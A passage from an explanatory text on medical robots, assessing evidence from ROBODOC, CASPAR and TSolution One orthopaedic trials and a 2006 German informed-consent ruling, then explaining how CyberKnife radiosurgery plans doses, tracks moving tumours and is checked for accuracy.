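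Most of these operations took place before anyone had good evidence for the reasoning. Three American clinics ran a randomised trial with 140 patients between 1992 and 1994, but the FDA did not approve the robot at that stage. German law let a manufacturer obtain the CE mark, the European certificate for sale, without clinical trials. In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) wrote that they still knew of no prospective study showing a better clinical outcome from robotic milling.

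### Straighter stems, more dislocations

Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to surgery by hand (80) or with ROBODOC (74), using the same type of cementless hip stem in both groups. They examined the patients before surgery and up to 24 months afterwards, using X-rays and three standard scores of hip condition. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%) the system failed and the surgeons finished by hand. The main results compare the other 61 patients with the manual group.

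| Outcome | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Mean angle between stem and femur | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Mean operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Patients with a dislocated hip | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for recurrent dislocation or pronounced limping | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

The last row leaves out two manual patients who had repeat surgery because of infection.

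As its designers intended, the robot left patients with legs closer to equal in length and with straighter implant stems, though the stems were straighter by only half a degree. Patients in the robot group also scored better on one of three scales at six months and on two at twelve. By 24 months the groups no longer differed on any of the scales, and far more of the robot patients had suffered a dislocation, in which the ball comes out of its socket.

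Leaving out the 13 converted patients weakens the comparison. Random assignment makes two groups alike only if everyone stays in their assigned group, and the converted patients may have had unusual hips. The usual remedy is to count all 74 patients assigned to the robot. If none of the 13 later dislocated a hip, the most favorable assumption for the robot, the rate would be 11 of 74, or 15%, still about four times the manual rate. Repeat surgery would fall to 11%. Honl and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001 for dislocation, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand trials. A plain chi-squared test on their counts gives about 0.005, or about 0.02 with all 74 patients included. The finding is therefore somewhat less secure than the published p-value suggests, and it rests on 14 dislocations in all, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

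Excluding the 13 converted patients probably also makes the robot look more accurate than it was. If their average leg-length difference matched the manual group's 0.96 cm, the mean for all 74 would be about 0.32 cm instead of 0.18, still a clear improvement over manual surgery. The figure for all 74 is more useful because a hospital that schedules a robotic operation can't know beforehand whether the robot will finish it. ROBODOC's designers had relied on the surgeon being able to take over whenever the robot stopped, and in this trial surgeons had to do so in more than one in six operations.

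### The muscle beside the bone

Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on damage to the hip's abductor muscles, the gluteus medius and gluteus minimus. These muscles run from the pelvis to the greater trochanter of the femur. They swing the leg outwards and keep the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a ruptured gluteus medius tendon. This is suggestive, but there is no proper comparison, because the surgeons were looking inside hips that had already gone wrong and no patient operated on by hand needed repeat surgery for the same reasons.

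ROBODOC cuts only bone, but using it could still harm muscle. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* (Bach, Winter and colleagues, 2002), a gait study from Innsbruck, describes how. The cutter goes straight down into the canal of the femur. Part of the greater trochanter is in its way, so some of that bone has to be removed, and the surgeon has to expose more of the femur and partly detach the gluteal muscles. During registration and milling, a rigid holder also keeps the leg turned outwards and pulled across the body as far as it will go.

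Bach and colleagues wanted to rule out harm to patients before their hospital adopted the robot for routine use. Six months after surgery, they filmed 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 conventional patients walking, and compared them with 40 healthy volunteers. The volunteers' hips swung outwards by up to 7.1 degrees during a step, compared with 1.4 degrees for ROBODOC patients and 1.1 degrees for conventional patients. Both patient groups walked abnormally, but the robot group was no worse.

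This result is less reassuring than the study's title suggests. Patients chose their operation instead of being randomised, and nobody measured their gait before surgery. Surgeons performing the conventional operation also reached the hip through the gluteal muscles, which Bach and colleagues thought might explain the poor gait in both groups. If the conventional operation already weakens these muscles, a further loss from the robot is harder to detect, especially with 25 patients in each group.

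A German comparison using a different robot, CASPAR, did find a loss of abductor strength. CASPAR, made by Orto-Maquet, also milled the femur to a plan and needed much the same exposure and leg position as ROBODOC. Siebel and Käfer (2005), in *Klinisches Outcome nach Roboter-assistierter versus konventionell implantierter Hüftendoprothetik*, followed 36 CASPAR hips and 35 conventional ones for 18 months on average. Abductor strength in the operated hip, measured with a spring balance, was 76% of that in the patient's other hip after CASPAR and 94% after conventional surgery. A positive Trendelenburg sign, in which the pelvis drops because the abductors can't hold it level, appeared in 61% of the CASPAR patients and 26% of the others. Robotic operations took 101 minutes, compared with 52 for conventional ones.

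CASPAR patients did not have significantly more complications, with two dislocations against one in the other group, but the groups were too small for anything except a very large difference to show. Both groups improved about equally on the Harris hip score, a widely used overall rating. An overall score can evidently miss a serious weakness in one set of muscles. This matters for the studies more favourable to ROBODOC, because they rely largely on such scores.

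The best of these comes from Japan, where surgeons at Kyowakai Hospital and Osaka University compared 75 hips milled by a robot with 71 they had rasped by hand. They followed the patients for at least five years, much longer than Honl and colleagues. Leg lengths varied less in the robot group, and the bone at the top of the femur had thinned less, which suggests that the stem was passing weight to the bone more evenly. The robot group had slightly better clinical scores at two and three years, but the difference was no longer significant at five. At least one of the surgeons had received funding from the company Imatron Japan.

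*Results of total hip replacement using the Robodoc surgical assistant system* (Schulz, Seide et al., 2007) reports on 143 consecutive ROBODOC operations between 1997 and 2002. Follow-up was complete for 97 of the hips and averaged 3.8 years. No stem showed signs of loosening, and the patients' average score doubled. But the robot directly caused technical complications in nine of the 97 cases (9.3%), a rate that Schulz and colleagues considered high. They conclude that the robot does as well as manual surgery, but a study without a manual comparison group can't establish that, particularly when about a third of the hips lack complete follow-up.

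### Exposure, practice or poor technique

The surgeons, not the robot, may have been at fault in the operations that went badly. The Innsbruck team used the same wide exposure without measurable extra harm, and the Japanese ROBODOC patients did at least as well as those who had manual surgery. Practice also seems to have mattered. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a lower court had accepted that one clinic's specially trained team had fewer complications with ROBODOC than other hospitals. Honl and colleagues randomised patients, but that doesn't even out surgeons' experience with each method. If inexperience was the cause, dislocations should have been most common among the first robot patients and rarer later.

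Poor technique doesn't fully explain the muscle weakness. Siebel and Käfer found the same muscles weakened at another hospital that used another manufacturer's robot. Surgeons also had to make a wide exposure because the cutter needed a straight path and the holder needed the leg in an awkward position. ROBODOC could also freeze when its cutter hit soft tissue, so surgeons had a practical reason to clear more of it away.

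Part of the damage depended on how the cutter moved, regardless of the surgeon. In one study, researchers virtually placed three stem designs in CT scans of arthritic hips and measured how much of the tip of the trochanter, where the abductors attach, the milling tool would remove. Straight stems required removing more bone than anatomically shaped ones. A five-axis cutter, which can tilt as it moves, removed less than a three-axis cutter. Honl and colleagues found their high dislocation rate with a five-axis ROBODOC, the type that should have removed less of the trochanter.

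The most likely explanation combines these causes. The robot made the exposure more demanding, and some teams coped with it better than others. The plan that instructed ROBODOC was almost impossible to misread, but it contained nothing about the muscle that the surgeon would have to move aside or detach to let the cutter in. A surgeon could therefore approve a good plan and the robot could carry it out to within a millimetre, yet the patient could still end up with a worse hip than a mallet and broach would have given. None of the robot's checks would have registered a fault, because they too covered only the bone, the cutter and the arm.

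If technique was mostly to blame, better training would have solved the problem without a change to the plan. But if the main cause was the cutter's path, the planning software could have helped by showing how much of the muscle's attachment each combination of stem and path would remove. The trochanter is bone, so it shows up clearly on CT. The computer study measured this loss, and a surgeon who saw the result might have picked a different stem.

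### The German claims and the 2006 judgment

The German press at first celebrated ROBODOC as an American innovation. Caetano da Rosa writes that opinion turned when patients who felt badly harmed began to speak out, and lawsuits were still in progress when she published in 2007. She also criticises the very idea of adapting an industrial robot for surgery, because the bone might have to fit the machine. The wide exposure and the rigid leg holder are good examples of this. KevinMD's *Nobody's safe* (2005), a blog post, quotes a news report that a group of German patients had called the robot "defective and dangerous" in a suit against the manufacturer, which was disclosed in one of the company's financial filings. This allegation establishes only that the dispute existed.

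In the case that reached the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), a surgeon had used ROBODOC in September 1995 to give a woman a cementless hip. The operation took five and a half hours. The judgment records that the prosthesis was implanted exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve, which a lower court identified as the sciatic nerve, and left her leg and foot permanently impaired. She sued the doctors and the clinic for damages, claiming that the doctors had made mistakes in her treatment and had not informed her properly. Two lower courts rejected her claim, and the Federal Court of Justice dismissed her appeal on 13 June 2006.

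The judges found no treatment error in the choice of ROBODOC itself. Doctors may use a new method if they responsibly compare its expected benefits and its foreseeable or suspected drawbacks with those of standard treatment, and the comparison justifies using it. The patient also hadn't proved a mistake during the operation. A medical expert had testified that fitting a new socket in such a tight space can overstretch the nerve, and that a surgeon can't always prevent this. If that happened to this patient, her injury came from a part of the operation that the surgeon did by hand.

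Her lawyers also pointed to the length of the operation. The courts accepted that installing the equipment and taking measurements made robotic surgery slower, but other factors also prolonged this operation, including extra reconstruction of the socket and the need to expose the nerve. The lower court's expert thought that duration had no influence on nerve damage. One study found more nerve injuries with ROBODOC than with manual surgery, but it dated from 2003, eight years after her operation, so nobody could have warned her about it.

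The more important part of the judgment concerns what patients must be told. The doctors had told her that there were two methods, that the robotic one was new, and what its known advantages and disadvantages were. The judges held that this was not quite enough. If the risks of a new method are not yet fully understood, the doctor must also tell the patient unmistakably that it may carry unknown risks. The patient can then choose between the standard method, with its known risks, and the new one, with its promised benefit and uncertain dangers. Standard treatment requires no such warning, because it would only confuse and worry patients. The doctors had not given her this warning, so they had failed in their duty.

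She still lost, because she had accepted the risk of the harm she suffered. Two doctors had warned her about nerve damage, and one had described in detail how it could affect her leg, although that warning concerned the conventional operation. Under German case law, a patient who knowingly accepted a risk that later materialised can't recover damages on the ground that the doctors failed to disclose a different one. On this reasoning, a patient whose gluteal tendon tore because of the robot's wider exposure might have had a better case if nobody had warned her of that danger.

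In a commentary on the ruling, *Aktuelles Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs*, Erbsen (2006) notes that the new warning has to be general, since nobody can describe a risk that is still unknown. The court has since treated an artificial spinal disc as a new method too. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) explains that a treatment can count as new even if the device has a CE mark. A surgeon using a certified device therefore still has to tell the patient what remains unknown.

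### TSolution One in knees

TSolution One, from the Californian company Think Surgical, is an updated version of ROBODOC that also mills bone by itself. Its main trial evidence concerns knee replacement, in which the robot shapes the ends of the femur and tibia (shin bone) to take metal parts. The comparison table in *Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a review of seven knee robots, lists TSolution One as the only active one.

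*Active robotic technologies for total knee arthroplasty* (Stulberg and Zadzilka, 2021) describes how surgeons instruct the robot. The manufacturer builds a model of the leg from a CT scan and drafts a plan based on the surgeon's usual preferences. The surgeon then reviews the size, position and angle of each implant part, makes any necessary changes, and formally accepts the plan. The company does more of the planning than in the original ROBODOC procedure, so the surgeon has more of its work to check. During milling, the robot stops if probes attached to the bones detect movement. The surgical team is explicitly responsible for protecting the soft tissues.

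The American trial ran from February 2017 to December 2018 and enrolled 115 patients, with no control group. Surgeons completed 107 of the operations entirely with the robot. In three of the other eight, the robot did no cutting, either because it was accidentally shut off or because it failed the check that it could reach the whole area. In the remaining five, it finished cutting the femur, but the surgeons had to cut some or all of the tibia by hand. Surgeons therefore did some or all of the cutting by hand in 7% of operations, compared with 18% in the trial by Honl and colleagues, though the comparison is loose because that trial involved a different joint and an older machine.

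In *Safe and effective use of active robotics for TKA*, Stulberg, Zadzilka and colleagues (2021) followed 115 patients for at least six months and found none of the complications they had defined in advance, which included fractures, dislocations, and damage to ligaments, nerves and blood vessels. The true rate of these complications could still be as high as about 2.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so the trial can't rule out uncommon harms.

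Stulberg and Zadzilka write that CT scans after three months showed every position under the robot's control to be within 1.5 mm or 1.5 degrees of the plan. But they also report that the angle of the tibial part differed from the plan by 0.2 ± 1.3 degrees. If 1.3 is the standard deviation, as is usual, roughly a quarter of patients would normally fall outside 1.5 degrees. The first claim therefore probably describes the average error for each position, not the error in every patient.

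The alignment of the whole leg was more than 3 degrees from the plan in 11.2% of cases. Alignment depends on ligament tension as well as the bone cuts, and TSolution One gives the surgeon no information about that tension. Surgeons decide whether to release a ligament after the robot has finished and left the operating field. As with ROBODOC in the hip, the robot's instructions cover the bone, and the surgeon has to deal with the soft tissue separately.

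It is still unclear whether patients benefit. The registry entry for Think Surgical's *TSolution One® Total Knee Arthroplasty Clinical Trial* lists leg alignment, not pain or function, as the primary endpoint. The company paid for the trial, and Stulberg was its paid consultant and held stock or options in it. The FDA cleared the robot for knees in October 2019 (Hackensack Meridian Health, *Robotic Knee Replacement*). Surgeons in South Korea, Japan and Singapore have used the older ROBODOC in knees for longer. According to Stulberg and Zadzilka, their reports show fewer badly aligned legs but no identifiable difference in clinical outcome, except for one that found slightly better quality of life. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, a 2017 review by Liow, Chin and colleagues, surgeons in Singapore, found little high-quality long-term evidence. The Think Surgical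 trial does not provide such evidence, because it had no control group and a minimum follow-up of six months.

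## CyberKnife: specifying a radiation dose and following a moving tumour

A radiation plan has to account for the tissue around the tumour, because every beam passes through some of it, whereas ROBODOC's plan could leave out the muscle around the bone. Stereotactic radiosurgery aims many weak beams at the tumour from different directions. Only where the beams cross do their doses add up to enough to destroy the tumour. The treatment requires no incision and takes one or a few sessions.

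The Swedish neurosurgeon Lars Leksell introduced radiosurgery in 1951. He fixed a metal frame to the patient's skull, which kept the head still and supplied the coordinates for aiming. The Gamma Knife, which he developed in the 1960s, surrounds the head with about 200 radioactive cobalt sources that all point at one spot. Radiosurgery can also use a linear accelerator, which produces a single X-ray beam and therefore has to move to irradiate the tumour from many sides (Adler, Schweikard and Achkire, 2017).

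Schweikard, Tombropoulos and colleagues, in *Planning for Image-Guided Radiosurgery*, write that the frame was very painful to attach, restricted radiosurgery to the brain, and ruled out dividing the dose over several sessions. Their alternative was a radiation source on a six-jointed robot arm, guided by cameras that tracked the patient's movements. This became the CyberKnife, which the neurosurgeon John Adler developed at Stanford University and the company Accuray sells. *Treatment Planning for a Radiosurgical System with General Kinematics* (Schweikard, Tombropoulos and colleagues, 1994) compared treatment plans for the new arm with plans from earlier machines. In these computer-generated plans, the arm's freedom of movement allowed a higher dose in the tumour and better protection of healthy tissue.

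*The CyberKnife® Robotic Radiosurgery System in 2010* (Kilby, Dooley and colleagues, 2010) reports that the CyberKnife had treated 30 patients by May 1997 and about 90,000 by June 2010. All five authors worked for Accuray, though they also include measurements made by hospitals. Reviewers disagree on how autonomous the machine is. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) puts it at Level 2–3, while *Surgery 4.0* lists radiosurgery alongside machines it places at Level 4. In the interview with Computer Vision News, Taylor called radiation therapy machines the first autonomous medical robots, but said the planning is typically a partnership between human and machine.

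### Asking for a dose instead of placing beams

In the older method, forward planning, the planner chooses the directions and shapes of the beams and how long each should stay on is worked out by the computer, which displays the resulting dose. The planner then changes the beams until the dose looks acceptable. *Motion Planning in Stereotaxic Radiosurgery* (Schweikard, Adler and Latombe) describes this as often difficult and slow, because structures such as the brain stem and the optic nerves block many of the beams' paths in and out. A CyberKnife treatment can use several hundred beams, and *Analysis of Ultrasound and Optical Coherence Tomography for Markerless Volumetric Image Guidance* (Schlüter, 2021) describes forward planning as suitable only for easy cases with few beams.

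In inverse planning, a clinician outlines the tumour and the organs at risk on the scan, then specifies the dose the tumour should receive and the most each organ may receive. The computer finds beams that meet these requirements. In the 2010 system, the radiation source could stop at between 23 and 133 points around the patient, depending on the part of the body being treated. The software placed 1,000 to 6,000 aiming points in the tumour, partly at random, and divided them among the stopping points. Each pairing of a stopping point and an aiming point gave one candidate beam, and the planner could exclude any that crossed a sensitive organ. The software then calculated how long each remaining beam should be switched on, and left most of them unused.

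This can be written as a linear programme, a problem in which every requirement is a sum with fixed coefficients. The dose is

d = A·w

where w lists the output of each beam and d lists the dose in each small block of tissue. The matrix A has a row for every block and a column for every beam, and each entry is the dose that one unit of that beam's output delivers to that block. In a simple version, the computer looks for the w that

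- makes the total output, Σwⱼ, as small as possible
- has no negative entries, since a beam cannot remove radiation
- gives every block of the tumour at least its minimum dose
- gives every block of each organ at most that organ's maximum.

Take one point in a tumour, one in the spinal cord, and two beams. These are the doses in gray (Gy) per unit of output:

| | Tumour | Spinal cord |
|---|---|---|
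| Beam 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Beam 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The clinician asks for at least 20 Gy in the tumour and at most 2 Gy in the cord. Beam 1 could supply the tumour dose alone with 20 units, but it would give the cord 4 Gy. Some of its output therefore has to move to beam 2. If the tumour gets exactly 20 Gy, then w₁ = 20 − 0.8w₂, and the cord receives

0.2(20 − 0.8w₂) + 0.05w₂ = 4 − 0.11w₂

The cord dose falls to 2 Gy when w₂ is about 18.2. Beam 1 then needs about 5.5 units, for a total of about 23.6. Using more of beam 2 would lower the cord dose further but raise the total, because replacing one unit of beam 1 takes 1.25 units of beam 2.

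If the clinician then lowers the cord limit to 1 Gy, no plan can deliver 20 Gy to the tumour and stay within that limit. Using beam 2 alone, at 25 units, reaches 20 Gy with the least dose to the cord, but the cord still receives 1.25 Gy. A linear programming solver can prove that no solution exists, so the planning system can report that the tumour dose and the cord limit contradict each other. ROBODOC had no equivalent, because a surgeon could specify an unwise implant position but not a self-contradictory one.

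The solver offers no such help with an organ that nobody outlined. Suppose the oesophagus lies in the path of beam 2 and receives 0.5 Gy per unit. The plan with the 2 Gy cord limit gives it 9.1 Gy, and nothing in the programme limits that dose. The cord limit even increased this dose by moving output from beam 1 to beam 2.

Two kinds of limit offer partial protection. Schlüter describes planners drawing artificial shells around the tumour, each with its own dose limit, so that the dose has to fall off quickly in every direction. They can also cap the output of each beam and of each stopping point. These limits apply whatever the tissue is, but a planner who doesn't know the oesophagus is there has no reason to set them low enough to protect it.

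The coefficients in A can also be wrong. Kilby and colleagues describe a fast method that traces each beam through the scan and allows for the density of the tissue it crosses. This method is only approximate in the lung, because electrons set loose by the beam travel further in low-density tissue. A slower method simulates the radiation statistically. If the coefficients are poor, the solver optimises the plan using incorrect doses, and a lung tumour planned to receive 20 Gy may receive a different dose.

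### When the goals conflict

Kilby and colleagues list the possibility of a contradictory instruction as a limitation of the CyberKnife's original planning method. This is fair from a planner's point of view, because the software did not show its progress while it calculated, and planners usually needed several attempts to specify a problem that had an acceptable solution.

Accuray's next method removed the absolute limits. The planner set goals and gave each a numerical weight, and the computer minimised the weighted sum of the deviations. This always produces a plan, even for the impossible request above, but the plan depends on the weights. If an excess gray in the cord counts less than 16 times as much as a missing gray in the tumour, the computer chooses 25 units of beam 2, which gives the full tumour dose and puts 1.25 Gy in the cord. If it counts more than 16 times as much, the computer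 chooses 20 units, which keeps the cord at its limit but gives the tumour only 16 Gy. A planner who enters 10 or 20 is choosing between a risk to the cord and a risk of undertreating the tumour, probably without knowing that the plan changes at 16. Kilby and colleagues say that planners cannot generally set these weights intuitively.

The method they favour ranks the goals instead of weighting them. The planner sets the maximum doses and lists the goals in order of priority, and the computer works through them one at a time. No later step can worsen an earlier result by more than the planner allows. In their prostate example, the computer first covers the target with the prescribed dose, then lowers the average dose to the rectum, then the average dose to the bladder, and finally cuts the number of beams from 303 to 173.

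A ranking is probably the better form of instruction, because it is much closer to how a doctor would explain the aims to a colleague. But the tumour dose is now a goal rather than a requirement, so contradictory instructions no longer produce an error message. A cord limit of 1 Gy yields a valid plan with 16 Gy in the tumour, and the clinician has to notice the shortfall.

Even a ranked goal may differ slightly from what the computer optimises. Doctors usually want high coverage, meaning that a large share of the target receives the full prescribed dose. Schlüter's programme minimises the total shortfall instead, because counting the underdosed blocks would make the problem much harder to solve. Ten blocks that are each short by 1 Gy have the same total shortfall as one block that is short by 10 Gy, but they make coverage worse. He also notes that very different solutions often score almost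 equally well. The clinician's instruction therefore determines the dose fairly closely, but not which beams deliver it.

A plan can have several hundred beams, too many to approve one by one, so people judge it by its dose. A dosimetrist, a specialist in planning, may prepare the plan under the supervision of a radiation oncologist and a medical physicist. They can look at lines of equal dose drawn over the scan, and at a dose-volume histogram, which plots how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. The histogram does not show where in an organ the high dose falls, and it has no curve for an organ that nobody outlined, so an omission is easier to catch by looking at the dose on the scan. *Planning for camera-guided robotic radiosurgery*, by Schweikard, Bodduluri and Adler, names transparency of the planning process as a design goal, along with shaping the dose to the tumour and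 making full use of the arm's movement.

### The outline as an instruction

The computer calculates the plan as if the outlines were exact, although drawing them takes judgement. CT supplies the densities needed to calculate the dose but shows soft tissue with poor contrast. Physicians therefore often outline the tumour on an MRI scan, or on a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer collects, and then transfer the outline to the CT scan. An error in aligning the two images puts the outline in the wrong place before beam planning begins.

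They draw the target in several layers. Schlüter explains that the gross tumour volume is the part visible on the scan. The clinical target volume adds tissue where cancer cells have probably spread but don't show on any scan. The planning target volume adds a safety margin for movement and imprecise positioning. After surgery there may be no visible tumour left, so the physician has to outline an area where cancer cells might remain.

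Two competent physicians can therefore draw different targets for the same patient, and small differences in the outline change the volume substantially. If one physician draws a tumour as a sphere with a radius of 10 mm and the other draws it with a radius of 11 mm, the second volume is a third larger. Adding a 2 mm margin around the smaller sphere increases its volume by 73%. A larger target is more likely to include the whole tumour, but it also exposes more healthy tissue to radiation, so it isn't necessarily safer. The robot can deliver either plan to within a millimetre, and measuring its accuracy can't show which physician was right.

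Software now does part of this work. The 2010 CyberKnife system could outline the prostate, bladder, rectum and nearby structures by fitting standard shapes to the scan, with little help from the user. Planners could save a sequence of goals as a script and reuse it for similar patients. By 2021, according to Schlüter, researchers were using earlier plans and deep learning to pick promising candidate beams. Commercial programs trained on clinicians' earlier outlines have since become common in radiotherapy, and as of 2025 and 2026 similar software also drafts dose plans.

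Automatic outlines are consistent, which removes some of the variation between physicians. But they aren't necessarily correct, because the software was trained on outlines drawn by people who disagreed with each other. A physician can also approve a finished outline of the spinal cord without looking at every slice, whereas drawing it slice by slice requires looking at each one.

### A new registration every minute

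The CyberKnife repeats its registration throughout the treatment, whereas ROBODOC found the femur once, using pins in the bone, and then relied on a clamp to keep it still. Two X-ray sources on the ceiling are used to take pictures from directions at right angles, so each picture shows movement along the other's line of sight. The software compares both pictures with artificial X-rays computed from the planning scan to calculate how far the patient has shifted and turned.

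The robot then re-aims the beam instead of moving the patient. Kilby and colleagues argue that the arm can be positioned more precisely than a patient, whose body does not move rigidly with the couch. Depending on the set-up, the robot can correct shifts of up to 10 or 25 mm in each direction, and its limit for rotations is between 1 and 5 degrees about each axis. A larger movement pauses the treatment until staff reposition the patient.

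The software looks for the skull when the tumour is in the head, and for the vertebrae when it is near the spine. The prostate, liver and pancreas move relative to the skeleton, so doctors implant three to five gold markers in or beside the tumour, usually a week or more before the planning scan so that the markers can settle. Some lung tumours are visible on X-rays and can be tracked without markers, which works best when the tumour is more than 15 mm across and away from the spine. Kilby and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that tracking without markers would suit slightly more than half of the candidates for lung radiosurgery.

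New images typically arrive every 30 to 60 seconds. Hoogeman's group in Rotterdam used treatment records from 57 patients to estimate the effect of the corrections. Over 15 minutes, targets in the head moved by up to 3.8 mm, and targets in the spine by up to 4.3 mm in patients lying on their backs and 12.3 mm in those lying face down, mostly because of breathing. With a correction every minute or two, the systematic error stayed below 0.2 mm in the head and 0.4 mm in the spine for nearly all patients lying on their backs. The records came from the CyberKnife's own tracking, so the study could measure patient movement but not detect errors in the tracking itself.

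The prostate moves less predictably. In a study of 21 patients, it moved less than 1 mm between images 90% of the time when the images were 30 seconds apart, and 81% when they were 60 seconds apart. An optional mode shortens the interval when movement increases. In one recorded treatment, the prostate shifted by about 3 mm and the system switched from an image every 30 seconds to one every 15. More frequent images would catch more movement but expose the patient to more radiation. Schlüter points out that movement that begins and ends between two images can go unnoticed.

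Unlike a robot's joint sensors, CyberKnife's X-ray images show the patient, but they are not a fully independent check because the same image comparison is used to aim the beam and to confirm its aim. If the software matched the wrong vertebra, the screen could show good alignment while the beam was a whole vertebra off. With gold markers, the software can compare their spacing with that in the planning scan and exclude a marker that has moved. It can't detect whether the tumour has shrunk or shifted relative to the markers if their spacing is unchanged.

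### Predicting where a breath will take the tumour

A lung tumour can move by a centimetre or more with each breath, far too fast to follow with one X-ray a minute. One option is gating, which switches the beam on only while the tumour passes through a chosen position. The CyberKnife instead moves the beam with the tumour, so the patient can breathe normally and the beam can stay on. *Robotic Motion Compensation for Respiratory Movement during Radiosurgery* (Schweikard, Glosser and colleagues, 2000) described this approach. A later paper, *Respiration tracking in radiosurgery*, explains the central step of inferring the tumour's position from skin movement whenever no X-ray is available.

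In the 2010 version, the patient wears a vest with three small lights. A camera system measures their positions about 30 times a second. Before the treatment starts, the machine takes X-rays at several points in the breathing cycle, and the software pairs each tumour position with the positions of the lights at that moment. It then fits a curve through the pairs. Suppose the tumour is at 0 mm when a light is at 0 mm, and at 12 mm when the light has risen by 4 mm. The simplest model is

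tumour position = 3 × light position

and when the light is at 3 mm, the software puts the tumour at 9 mm. The real system fits a separate model for each light and each direction, and averages the three lights' estimates. It can also use different curves for breathing in and breathing out, since a tumour may take one path up and another one down.

The arm also needs time to react, and Kilby and colleagues give the total delay as 115 milliseconds. If a tumour moves back and forth over a 20 mm range in a smooth wave, completing a cycle every 4 seconds, its top speed is about 16 mm per second. A beam sent to its current position would then arrive up to 1.8 mm behind. The software therefore aims at where it expects the tumour to be 115 milliseconds later. Floris Ernst, a researcher in Lübeck quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Faster respiratory motion prediction aids radiotherapy*, said that such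 predictions can never be perfect or work equally well in every patient.

The greater danger is that the link between chest and tumour movement changes, for example because the patient relaxes and begins to breathe more with the belly. The lights still move regularly, so their motion may not show that the tumour is at 7 mm when the model puts it at 9 mm. Only another X-ray can reveal the error. The machine takes X-rays throughout the treatment and compares the tumour's measured position with the model's estimate. If the gap exceeds a set limit, the treatment pauses, and staff check the model or build a new one. Otherwise, the machine adds the new measurement to the model, which keeps the latest 15. The X-rays are a good independent check because they don't depend on the lights, but they are only occasional, and the beam follows the model between them.

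### Collisions and stops

CyberKnife moves a heavy radiation source close to a patient who has to lie still, and staff cannot stay in the room because of the radiation. They watch from a console that displays the X-ray images and a graph of all corrections so far, and they can interrupt the treatment at any time. A surgeon can watch ROBODOC's cutter and inspect the cavity afterwards, but radiation has no visible effect on the day of treatment.

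The planning software restricts the arm to paths between known stopping points. It adds stops without radiation if the direct route would cross an obstacle or the safety zone, a virtual boundary around the couch and the patient. The zone protects patients only while they stay inside it. For safety, the arm also moves slowly, as ROBODOC's did. Schlüter puts its speed at 3 or 4% of the maximum of about 2 metres per second, or 60 to 80 mm per second.

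Most of the automatic interlocks (conditions that stop the machine) depend on position. The machine stops if the patient has moved too far or the breathing model no longer fits. Like ROBODOC, the CyberKnife can safely stop partway through. A pause leaves the patient partly treated, and the machine can deliver the remaining beams once the staff have corrected the problem.

### Film inside a dummy patient

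Hospitals test the whole process, from scan to treatment, with an end-to-end test on a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient. The phantom contains a ball, and inside the ball are two sheets of film at right angles that darken where radiation hits them. Staff scan the phantom, outline the ball, plan a treatment and deliver it as they would for a patient. They then measure the distance between the centre of the darkened area and the centre of the ball. Unlike the tracking display, the film provides an independent check, because it records where the radiation went regardless of what the robot and the X-ray software report.

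Kilby and colleagues collected these published results for phantoms that kept still:

| Tracking method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Skull, early version without correction for rotation | 1.1 mm |
| Skull, later version | 0.4 mm |
| Gold markers | 0.3 to 0.7 mm |
| Spine | 0.5 to 0.6 mm |
| Lung tumour without markers | 0.9 mm (one measurement) |

Accuray specified a maximum error of 0.95 mm for a still target and 1.5 mm for one that moves with breathing. The robot arm itself can return to a position to within 0.12 mm, so most of the error comes from elsewhere, including the planning scan. When testers spaced the scan's slices 3.75 mm apart instead of 1.25 mm, the average error grew by 0.7 mm.

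To simulate breathing, testers put the phantom on a moving table. Later versions of the system kept the total error to 0.6 mm or less with 25 mm of movement. Breathing motion blurred the edge of the dose by more than 8 mm without tracking and by at most 1 mm with it, even when the chest and the target moved out of step. Another group reproduced the irregular breathing of two real patients. At least 97% of the film matched the dose given to a still phantom, but the tolerance was 3% in dose and 3 mm in position, much looser than the 0.6 mm and 1 mm in the other tests.

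A phantom is easier to treat accurately than a patient because its tissues don't deform and its target is a ball with a known edge. Since the edge is known, the test doesn't check whether a physician has outlined a real tumour correctly. The test also measures only where the dose is centred. If the machine delivered twice the intended dose to the right place, the centre of the dark area would not move.

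Hospitals therefore need to test the amount of radiation separately. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) has issued guidance on checking robotic radiosurgery machines every day, month and year. Its recommendations include a monthly end-to-end test, as cited in *Routine machine quality assurance tests for a self-shielded gyroscopic radiosurgery system* (Lee, Tolakanahalli and colleagues, 2025). The Canadian *Technical Quality Control Guidelines for CyberKnife® Technology* (2016) note that the original AAPM report covered only the fixed beam-shaping system, one of several on the machine, and that many issues still needed research. Wang, Descovich and colleagues (2024) extended the guidance to newer components in *AAPM task group report 135.B*. They emphasised education because relatively few hospitals own such a machine and fewer physicists know it well.

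Physicists can check an individual patient's plan by having a second program recalculate the dose from the planned beams. *One-Year Experience with Gyroscopic Radiosurgery Patient Specific Quality Assurance* reports that one such program, CKMU, is popular among CyberKnife users. Recalculating the dose catches mistakes in the planning software's arithmetic. But any such program needs measurements of the strength of the machine's beams, and narrow beams are hard to measure because the dose changes steeply across their width. If a physicist enters the same faulty measurement into both programs, both will calculate the same wrong dose.

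## Radiation errors that passed the checks

Faulty beam measurements of this kind led to overdoses for 145 patients in Toulouse between April 2006 and April 2007, and for 76 in Springfield, Missouri, between 2004 and 2009. At both hospitals, the planning software had the wrong figures for the strength of the narrowest beams. Both used stereotactic equipment from the German company Brainlab, mostly to treat small brain lesions. The equipment has no robot arm, but doctors instruct it much as they do the CyberKnife, by specifying a dose.

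### A chamber too large for the beam

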